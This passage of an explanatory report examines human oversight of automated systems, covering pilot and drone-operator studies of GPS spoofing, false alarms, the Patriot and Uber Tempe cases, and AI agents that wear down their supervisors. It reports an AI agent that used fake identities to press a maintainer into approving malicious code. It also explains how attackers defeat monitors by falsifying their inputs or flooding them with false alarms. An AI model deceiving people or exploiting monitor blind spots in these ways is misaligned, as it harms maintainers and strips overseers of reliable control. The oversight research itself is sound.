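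On average, beginners responded after 52 seconds, intermediate students after 47 and advanced students after 42. The study reports a highly significant effect of expertise (*F* = 221.90), but the test appears to be wrong. Comparing the level numbers (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times, as if they were two sets of measurements, gives exactly the same value. The ten-second difference may be real, but this test is not evidence for it because it shows only that the times are larger than the level numbers.

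The outcomes are better evidence that experience helped. The researchers recorded whether each student interpreted the situation correctly, fell for the false readings or lost control. These outcomes were significantly associated with experience (*p* = 0.005), and experienced students were more likely to use the radio when they were unsure. But the study does not report how many students succeeded, so there is no detection rate to compare with the Duke experiment's.

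Even when they responded to a problem, all the students seemed to assume at first that an instrument had failed, not that they were under attack. This was a reasonable guess on the second and third routes, because the false readings included airspeed, which aircraft normally measure from air pressure rather than GPS. The scenarios may therefore have looked more like instrument faults than real GPS spoofing would.

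Students spent about 71 percent of their viewing time on the main flight display and related readings, which included the false data. Students who spent more time looking there tended to take longer to notice the problem, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.189). The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so on the first route a student could discover the deception by comparing the map with the main flight display.

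Workload ratings did not differ significantly with experience. They were relatively low, perhaps because a simulator poses no real danger. All three flights involved an attack, so the study can't show how much the attacks added to the workload. In the 2020 experiment, 29 of the 30 airline pilots said the false traffic had increased their workload.

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) included flights without an attack. On a scale from 0 to 100, pilots' workload averaged 24 with neither an attack nor a warning, and 49 with an attack but no warning. However, the two conditions used different pilots, and those under attack had far more flying experience.

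The airline pilots responded to false alarms quickly, as they had practised, and the attacker could exploit those responses. The students had no alarm, so they first had to notice that something was wrong, and then they tended to blame a fault rather than an attack. Training people to obey alarms faster would not help in the students' situation and could make the pilots' problem worse.

### Suspicion and distrust

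Suspicion differs from distrust, which is the expectation that an instrument will be unreliable, whatever the reason. In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield define suspicion as a combination of uncertainty, extra mental effort to explain what is happening, and a belief that someone may intend harm. They argue that distrust can lead to suspicion, while trust inhibits it.

An operator who knows that a drone's GPS is inaccurate near tall buildings may use the camera there instead, without suspecting an attack. If the map shows the drone over a wheat field while the camera shows a church, she may wonder whether the map is old, the video is delayed or an attacker has changed the reported position. Considering these possibilities takes time, but may also lead her to discover an attack.

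Researchers at the University of Virginia have studied suspicion together with an automatic attack monitor called the Sentinel. In October 2014, they tested a prototype on a small research drone by simulating attacks on its navigation and camera systems (Horowitz, Beling and colleagues, 2015, *Security Engineering Project*).

*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 32 Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios. Some scenarios had an attack without an alert, and others had an alert without an attack. More suspicious officers performed worse, as measured by decision quality and time taken.

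Operators became more suspicious when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred alone. In his dissertation, Gay explains that an alert can prompt operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may make them suspicious.

Officers had the most trouble when an attack occurred without an alert. They became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. About 17 percent of their responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 22 percent as over-reliance on the system. These percentages are consistent with 64 responses, from two scenarios per officer, of which 11 would be less desirable and 14 over-reliant. When an alert was false, 95 percent of responses were highly desirable.

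These results do not prove that suspicion itself makes people perform worse. An attack without an alert is confusing, and the confusion could both raise suspicion and slow the response. An officer who noticed nothing might respond quickly but incorrectly.

The over-reliance is understandable, because a monitor's silence is often good evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose one mission in ten is under attack, and the monitor detects 90 percent of attacks and never raises a false alarm. If it stays silent, the chance of an attack falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But if attackers use only methods that the monitor can't detect, the chance is still 10 percent even when the monitor is silent.

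A suspicious supervisor can delay a correct response by continuing to look for the cause, even when the response would be right whatever the cause. The airline pilots did not need to understand the false glideslope before abandoning the landing. Eleven of them then chose an approach that did not use the instrument landing system, because they could not tell which part of it was at fault.

For decisions that depend on the cause, the extra time spent identifying it may be worthwhile. An operator can order a drone to fly home by GPS if its camera has failed, but the same order may send it somewhere else if an attacker is falsifying the GPS signal.

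The Virginia team's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), a report from the US defence research centre SERC, suggests using simulations to teach operators to stay reasonably suspicious even without an alert, and not to follow automatic recommendations blindly. This is a plausible response to the over-reliance in the 2019 experiment, but constant suspicion would add to the workload of an operator supervising several machines.

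### Why repeated false alarms weaken real ones

The officers handled nearly all the false alerts well, but they saw only a few. Results were more mixed in the experiment by Gontar and colleagues, where 11 pilots who were not under attack flew the same approach with and without a single false warning from air traffic control. All 11 turned at the right point without the warning, but three turned too early with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

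After the false warning, the average workload rating rose from 24 to 37. Pilots also spent about 39 percent of their viewing time on the basic flight instruments instead of 60 percent, probably because they were checking other instruments for signs of an attack. Their trust in the aircraft's systems did not fall noticeably. One false warning can therefore distract people without making them ignore the next one.

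Repeated false alarms are more damaging than a single one. Gontar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had experienced false alarms responded more slowly and reluctantly to real ones, especially under a high workload. In the airline experiment by Smith and colleagues, some pilots said they normally received at most one instruction a year from the collision-avoidance system, so they had little reason to doubt the first. But the pilots lost patience, and by the end of a single flight, 26 of the 30 had turned the instructions off.

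The pilots never met a real aircraft on a collision course after the false aircraft, so the experiment did not measure how much slower they would have responded. But with the instructions off, the system could not have told them how to avoid a real aircraft, and the 11 pilots who had switched the system off completely would have received no warning.

An attacker can make a good detector less useful by adding false alarms. Suppose an operator checks the same share of alarms as usually turn out to be real. If the detector raises ten real alarms and ten false ones, she checks half of them and should find about five attacks. If an attacker adds 80 false alarms, only 10 percent are real. She now checks one alarm in ten and should find only one attack, even though the detector still flags all ten.

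Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that show which system is affected and how certain the threat is. A supervisor could then check the most certain threats first. But an attacker who can make false warnings look certain would make this ranking unreliable, so the supervisor still needs another way to check warnings.

### Evidence from outside the attacked channel

Pilots in the 2020 experiment often recognised false information by comparing it with something the attacker had not changed. Air traffic controllers, for example, could not see the false aircraft. Of the ten pilots who landed despite the first ground warning, seven had identified it as false, and five felt able to ignore it because the weather was good. Lights beside the runway showed that the glideslope was wrong, but pilots could see them only late in the approach.

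Fog would have made these checks harder, even if the attack were no more sophisticated, because the pilots could not have seen the ground or the runway lights. A second opinion by radio also requires an open channel. In the 2018 experiment, the controller who warned of a possible attack also banned further radio contact for security reasons, so the pilots could not ask which system was affected.

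A monitor that runs on a separate computer is only partly independent. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned experiment in which an attacker changes a drone's route and alters the ground display to hide the deviation. The monitor, called Sentinel, runs on its own computer, so it can still alert the operator when the display is false. But Sentinel checks for signs of an attack in data sent by the drone. If the drone sends a false position that agrees with all the other data, Sentinel will receive the same false information.

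The operator can use the drone's video to detect false coordinates on the map, but an attacker who controls the ground station may be able to falsify both if both reach the operator through it. The operator could avoid this problem by telephoning someone who can see the drone, provided the number came from a trusted source.

Agreement among several people can also mislead a supervisor, because they may not be independent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that used fake identities during a cyber test to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but anyone who treated the identities as separate people would have counted the same agent several times.

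The value of independent evidence can be added to the earlier calculation for the Duke operators, who recognised 78 percent of attacks and wrongly judged 16 percent of false warnings to be real. Let *q* be the chance that an attack also falsifies the evidence an operator uses to check it, and suppose she then misses the attack. If one warning in 100 is real, she does better than a system that ignores every warning only if

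0.01 × 0.78 × (1 − *q*) × *L* > 0.99 × 0.16 × *K*,

where *L* and *K* are again the costs of a lost drone and a needless return. With fully independent evidence (*q* = 0), *L* has to be about 20 times *K*, as before. If half of the attacks also falsify her evidence, it has to be about 41 times *K*, and if nine in ten do, about 203 times.

At *q* = 1, the left side is zero. The supervisor catches no attacks but still sends good drones home, so her checks are not justified at any value of *L*. She can make the system more secure against an attack only if her evidence does not depend on the channel under attack. Even then, her checks help only if she uses the evidence in time and avoids too many needless interventions.

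## What goes wrong when human factors are left out of the design, and what helps

A design can name a person as the last safeguard without giving her the evidence, time or practice needed to act as one. Investigators found versions of this mistake in two well-documented cases, one involving a weapon and the other a test car.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The aircraft were a British Tornado, hit on 23 March as it returned to Kuwait, and a US Navy F/A-18, hit on 2 April.

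In the Tornado case, the battery's crew decided to fire in self-defence. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at them, and they had about a minute. The battery had sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but had received no answer.

Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found both technical failures and failures in how the US Army had prepared the crew. Patriot's software classified anti-radiation missiles by criteria so broad that an aircraft could match them, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had trained for generic threats rather than false alarms, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, which made it harder to compare its radar picture with anyone else's. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software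 would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but most of their evidence came from the software they were supposed to check. The aircraft's failure to reply seemed to confirm the threat, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

The F/A-18 case also involved confusion about who would fire. The software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers to be ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at once. Patriot waits for a person's confirmation only in some modes, so an order that is safe in one mode can be fatal in another.

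In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the Army's practice of training operators to trust the software. Heavy missile attacks might justify that approach, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that misidentified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved, which meant changing the software, displays and training. However, a crew that checks more carefully takes longer to fire at a real missile.

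### The Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's software, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator behind the wheel had to watch the road, take over in an emergency, and also monitor messages on a screen. The design was human-on-the-loop because the car kept driving unless the operator intervened.

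The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Keeps changing the label, including to "bicycle" | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 1.2 | Recognises the danger, then holds back for one second | |
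| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Several failures were technical. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software drove. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) cites Uber's explanation that it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

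The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the board also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators too little and done too little about their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

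The alert came far too late to help. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so the alert needed to come at least 3.4 seconds before impact. The software had already detected an object by then, but it gave no alert while its classification of the object was uncertain. Uber had reduced false braking by leaving rare emergencies to a person, but people watch less carefully when emergencies are rare.

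### Listing the shared decisions

Designers can look for such gaps before they build anything. A research group at the University of Notre Dame has developed methods for this while working on DroneResponse, a system of rescue drones with human supervisors.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) proposes 17 questions for each point where people and drones share a decision. They cover what triggers an intervention, what information the person and the drone each need, what the drone may do without permission, and how it should respond to a command.

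In one of their examples, a drone is following a person in a river when its battery runs low. It requests a replacement from the other drones before flying home. They choose one, but the operator can assign a different one. None of the 17 questions covers how long a person needs to respond or what happens if nobody does, so the last two rows below are additions with invented times.

| Question | Answer |
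|---|---|
| What is the shared decision? | Which drone takes over the tracking |
| Who has authority? | The drones choose, and the operator can overrule them |
| What prompts the handover? | The battery falls below a set level |
| What information does the choice require? | The location of every drone |
| How long is there? | The first drone can stay for six minutes and a replacement needs four to arrive, so the operator has two minutes |
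| What if nobody answers? | The drones' own choice stands |

The response in the last row has to suit the mission. Most drones fly home when their batteries run low. But Navy staff told the researchers that a drone that can float should instead land in the water and act as a beacon if it has found someone who fell overboard and no other help is near.

Agrawal and colleagues developed the questions from five types of mission and then applied them to firefighting, using notes from earlier meetings with firefighters. They had not yet used the questions in live interviews or built the resulting designs, so the work shows that the questions produce usable descriptions but does not show whether they prevent accidents.

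### From a hazard to a requirement

*Hazard analysis for human-on-the-loop interactions in sUAS systems*, a 2021 paper by Vierhauser and others from the same group, uses hazard trees to show how decisions can go wrong. Each tree connects a possible accident to the points where a person interacts with the drone, the factors that could cause a mistake there and ways to reduce the risk. Six experts used the trees to identify hazards in drone missions, and the researchers found that the trees covered a wide variety of uses.

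Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, start from the losses to avoid and work back to their causes. They studied a system in which software proposes plans for several drones and an operator approves or rejects them. One hazard leads to a requirement in five steps:

1. **Loss:** the mission fails or someone dies.
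2. **Hazard:** the drones do not complete their tasks.
3. **Unsafe action:** the operator approves a plan too late, when it no longer meets the mission's goals.
4. **Cause:** the plan was not urgent when it arrived but became urgent while it waited, and the operator did not know.
5. **Requirement:** the system must alert the operator when a waiting task becomes urgent.

Everyone in this example is careful, and every component works. The operator is working through her list in a sensible order, but one item has changed.

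The same approval can also be late because the software revises its plan too often. If it does so every 20 seconds and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge a plan, she never finishes. The researchers therefore also require that constant updates not prevent the operator from responding. The full analysis produced 130 such causes, 65 recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

In a human-on-the-loop system, the corresponding mistake is objecting too late. An alert helps only if it arrives early enough for the operator to understand the plan and stop it, so the requirement should specify a minimum warning time. For instance, designers could require an alert at least 60 seconds before the drone commits to its plan, if trials show that nearly all operators can respond in that time. Each new alert also takes some of the operator's attention, which is why Johnson and colleagues recommend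 repeating the analysis after every change.

### Testing the system with human mistakes

During a test flight in spring 2023, one of the Notre Dame group's drones crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400.

In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) describe four mistakes by a drone pilot who normally only supervised. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the geofence, had left the throttle above neutral, lost track of the drone's path and reacted too late. The researchers note that studies attribute 65 to 85 percent of accidents in systems like theirs to human error, but they call blaming the operator "very shortsighted".

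A throttle in the wrong position may do nothing while software flies the drone, then take effect when the pilot takes control. A designer could make the drone hold its height during a handover until the pilot moves the throttle to neutral. This would add a step in an emergency, so pilots would have to practise it.

Chambers and colleagues look for such weaknesses with fuzz testing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see which ones cause failures. They apply it to human actions at three levels:

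- In simulation, software plays the part of the people, so the researchers can run many tests without risk.
- Real people then carry out selected tests with simulated drones, which shows whether they understand what the drone is doing.
- Finally, people repeat the tests they have passed with real drones outdoors, where they also have to cope with sun glare and physical danger.

In one fuzz test, the pilot pushes the throttle up during an automatic take-off and later switches to a less automated mode. The mission commander then orders the drone home. The researchers report finding distinct problems at every level. But fuzz testing can only find mistakes that someone included in the set of possible actions.

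### Displays that show mode and confidence

The Patriot commander needed to know that the battery would fire by itself, and the Uber operator needed to know that the software's output was uncertain. Better displays could have shown both facts, but a supervisor can read only a limited amount.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 26 students watched recordings of simulated drone missions. The display showed a reason for each change in a drone's behaviour, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or verify them all. The researchers then showed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence was low, and otherwise coloured the border of its information box.

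That leaves the supervisor more attention for doubtful decisions, but it hides the explanation when a drone is confident and wrong. In one of the recordings, a drone mistook a ball for a person and followed it.

There is some direct evidence that showing people an automated system's confidence helps. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, 30 instructor pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on their aircraft. The half who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than the half who knew only its overall reliability. In a 2013 driving simulator study, Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who could see the automation's uncertainty took over faster when necessary, but they also spent less time watching the road. That would be dangerous if the display showed high confidence when the automation was wrong.

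A second kind of display warns that the machine is working harder than usual. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, say weapons designers typically treat the operator as "a complete afterthought". In their example, seaweed fouls an uncrewed boat's propeller, and the boat increases its engine power to keep its speed. Everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit. They want the automation to show the operator that it is compensating and how quickly the problem is growing. They call this graceful degradation, but report no test of it.

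People may also need help understanding what their machines can do. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and others in which a software assistant helped people plan for a team of exploration robots. Those who had the assistant understood the robots' abilities more accurately and explored more efficiently. But the assistant is another piece of software that can mislead the operator.

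### Autonomy that depends on the machine's uncertainty

A machine can also request human help when its confidence is low. For example, Abraham and colleagues propose that a rescue drone switch temporarily from human-on-the-loop to human-in-the-loop control when its vision software may be unreliable.

The drone would estimate reliability in two ways. It would analyse the same picture several times with different parts of the vision model switched off, since widely varying answers suggest uncertainty. It would also compare current conditions with those in its training pictures, because software trained in clear weather can give wrong answers with high confidence in snow.

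| Confidence that it has found a person | Vision software reliable here? | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Starts tracking and tells the operator |
| High | No | Sends an urgent request for permission to track |
| Medium | Either | Sends a low-priority alert and continues its current task |

In one example, the drone has a confidence score of 0.43, above the 0.4 at which it would normally start tracking. But it is snowing, and the training pictures contained too little snow, so the drone prompts the operator before tracking. The operator can confirm the find, reject it or request more pictures.

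The drawback is that requests arrive in a burst, because snow affects every drone at once. If six drones each find a possible victim every two minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks alone take up all of the operator's time. Abraham and colleagues suggest ranking the requests and letting the other drones act on their best estimates until the operator can review what they did. But those drones would be acting alone in the conditions where their software is least reliable.

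The researchers built parts of the system but did not test it as a whole or determine the best thresholds, so nobody has measured its effect on a mission. The system also would not help with errors the machine cannot detect, such as a stealthy GPS attack.

### Help for an overloaded supervisor

A system can change its level of autonomy in response to the supervisor's state instead of the machine's. In a 2009 experiment, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser had people supervise simulated air and ground vehicles while watching a map for changes. When a person began to miss changes, software took over recognising targets. People noticed more changes and reported less workload than when the software always did this for them.

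Agrawal and colleagues mention research in which frequent changes in autonomy reduced operators' situation awareness and forced them to keep reassessing what the drones were doing. A designer can limit these changes by making the system wait before switching back, but the supervisor will then sometimes have more or less help than she needs. Help that starts after she has missed something also comes too late for that event.

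### Practice with rare failures

An operator who has never seen the automation fail has little reason to expect a failure. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures during training helps, with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced failures of the aid in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, but this was not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. Seeing an earlier failure did not reliably protect the drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment either.

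Practice takes people away from their normal work, and its benefit may fade unless they repeat it. Operators who see too many failures in training may also intervene when the machine is working well.

### A safe state when nobody responds

A fallback is an action the machine takes when its supervisor does not respond in time. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a fallback in the Tempe car. For the NTSB's investigation, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

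Those simulations leave out the needless braking that Uber wanted to avoid, which can cause a rear-end crash. After the accident, Uber nonetheless left Volvo's system on during tests, removed the one-second delay and put a second operator back in the car.

No single fallback is safe in every situation. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and a spoofed drone that tries to hover may keep drifting. The designer has to choose a fallback for each situation and make sure it does not depend on the component that has failed.

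### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

These remedies come from machines that people monitor. In August 2026, two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society applied the same concerns to AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers design agents in ways that damage the skills users need to oversee them.

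They describe three ways this can happen. A user gets tired of approving requests and stops reading them. Over months, she loses skills she no longer practices because the agent does the work. A newcomer may never develop those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no new experiments, and the evidence they cite is uneven. Decades of automation research support the general claim that passive monitoring reduces awareness and skill. For agents, they cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also cite users' own accounts of boredom and initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this evidence comes from tracking people who oversee agents for months to measure whether they get worse at it. The prediction that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore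 plausible, but the evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting harm.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to sound confident. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a developer who counted each approval as a success would have rewarded most of the dangerous commands. This risk is a good reason to check approvals against an independent measure before training on them.

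Their proposals fall into six groups. They themselves acknowledge the drawbacks of friction and monitoring. The other drawbacks follow from what each proposal requires.

| Proposal | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's | Slower work, and users may dislike it |
| Better-designed decisions | The user reviews related changes together | A harmful step may already have taken effect |
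| Monitoring of oversight | The employer plants known errors to see whether she catches them | Workplace surveillance, and people may work to the measure |
| Training | She regularly does the task without AI | Lost output |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotations and shared shifts | More staff and more handovers |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving the work | She may know less about it than the person who requested it |

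Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The first reason is stronger, since rapid change makes both harm and adaptation hard to predict. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because tired people do not read explanations closely.

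Others have proposed giving supervisors fewer decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends matching approval and monitoring to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable. This would save supervisors' attention for the actions that matter most. But good performance on routine work is weak evidence about rare failures, and a long run of success also makes supervisors complacent.

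### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and must enable an overseer to:

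- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

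These rules would not have applied directly to either case above. The Act excludes military systems, and its requirements apply to cars and many drones only through separate EU rules for vehicles and aviation.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready.

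Article 14 covers most of what an overseer needs, including information, authority and a safe way to stop the machine, but it sets no standard for how many errors the overseer has to catch or how quickly. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules in general list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can. Awareness of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard by itself, since some of the Volvo drivers crashed even after being taught about their car's limits.

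### Green's objection and a possible reply

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The promise of oversight still makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The policies also shift blame from the officials and companies responsible for a system to the person who operates it.

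The Tempe case shows how the operator can end up with the blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death, but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was inattentive, but Uber had also decided to disable the car's emergency braking and leave her alone in it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. Regulators could meet the demand for evidence by writing oversight requirements that a system can pass or fail in a test. For a rescue drone, a requirement might read: "In a four-hour simulated mission with one unannounced attack, at least 90 percent of trained operators must put the drone into a safe state within 60 seconds." A second requirement would have to limit needless interventions,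 because an operator who recalled every drone would pass the first.

Such a test is practical but takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of operators would succeed, the provider would need 29 successes in 29 independent trials, or 45 in 46 if one operator failed. The provider would also have to repeat the test after a major change to the software or the display. People may be more alert in a test than in their third month on the job, so the provider would have to plant errors during normal work as well.

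If the system fails the test, the provider has to change the design or stop claiming that a person makes it safe, which answers Green's worry about false reassurance. The test also puts the burden of proof on the provider before anyone can blame an operator. But passing would show only that people can catch the system's errors. An agency might still have no good reason to let software help decide who loses a benefit, and the public review that Green proposes would have to settle that separately.
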